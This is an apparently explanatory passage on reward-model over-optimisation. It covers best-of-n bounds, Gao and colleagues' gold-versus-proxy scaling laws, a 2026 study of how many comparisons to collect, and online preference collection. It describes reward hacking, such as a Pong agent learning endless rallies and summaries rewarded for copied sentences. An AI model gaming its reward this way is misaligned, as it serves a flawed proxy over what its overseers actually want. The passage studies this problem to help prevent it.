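Selecting a little with the reward model improves the answers, but selecting heavily turns up the strange answer. A policy that could choose any answer would give that one every time and score 0, even though the reward model's average error is tiny.

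A small average error gives some protection when the search is limited. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was before, so it can't magnify the average error more than n times. Compared with choosing among the n answers by their true scores, the system loses at most 2n times the average error. With an average error of 0.0001, that is 0.002 points for n = 10. For n = 10,000 it is 2 points, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the coverage problem again, because a wide search can favor answers too rare to affect the average error much.

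Collecting more random comparisons is a slow way to fix the problem. The strange answer appears in one of every 5,000 comparisons on average, so it takes about 23,000 to have a 99% chance of including it even once.

Something similar happened in the 2017 experiments on the Atari game Pong. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could judge the agent's new behavior as it appeared.

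Stiennon and colleagues observed the decline with human judges. They optimised summaries increasingly hard against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they kept 10% for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

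The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and α has nothing to do with the probability in the previous section. To see what the best-of-n formula implies, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. This corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still held.

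With a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the paper reports no simple formula for this effect. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial model. Penalising that distance during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score reached at any given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

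Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average on the gold scale, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores still gives better answers on average. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or something else was also going wrong. Large errors on rare answers, as in the example above, would make the gold score fall.

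### How hard to optimise with a given number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the formula for data that Gao and colleagues lacked. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts come from *Arena human preference 140k*, an open dataset that LMArena released in 2025. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each, found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score on new prompts.

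The highest gain grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 1.02. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it by only 0.79.

The reasoning behind the formula starts from a simple selection problem:

1. Suppose that the true scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Knowing the score of one answer then says nothing about any other.
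2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so at best it can pick the best of those 2M.
3. The best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. With m = 2M, the gain therefore grows no faster than √(log M).
4. A learner can come close to this limit. If it compares every pair among √(2M) answers, it uses about M comparisons and can rank all of them. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so the gain is smaller only by a factor of about √2.

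Limiting the KL divergence from the original policy to K gives a second cap, σ√(2K). The smaller cap applies, so K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so n can grow as a power of M.

The first assumption is unrealistic, since the value of a reward model is that it can score answers nobody compared. Even so, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak scores, depending on the model and the labels. It still fit well when the labels were sampled from the gold model's scores under the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, though √(log M) fit significantly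 better for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon becomes a poor investment.

### Collecting answers during training

Changing which answers people compare may help more. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind in several ways. In the standard offline method, the original model writes all the pairs of answers, and a judge compares each pair before training begins. Their online method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so the judge always sees answers from the latest version.

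They also added a small positive constant to every training signal. This prevented collapse, which earlier online methods tended to suffer after a while. Their reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, and the system uses that estimate to choose which answers to show the judge. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method did as well as the offline method did with 200,000.

They also project that a million online comparisons would do as well as a billion offline ones. This projection is much less certain, because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they tested.

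The judge in these experiments was a reward model based on a larger language model and trained on real human feedback, so the tenfold saving doesn't account for the practical difficulties of working with people. Ziegler and colleagues ran into those difficulties in 2019. People preferred the summaries from their online method to those from the offline one about 65% of the time, when each method used 60,000 labels. But by the time the researchers found out that a labeller was careless, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's answers. They say this is why they failed to notice and correct the labellers' habit of rewarding copied sentences.
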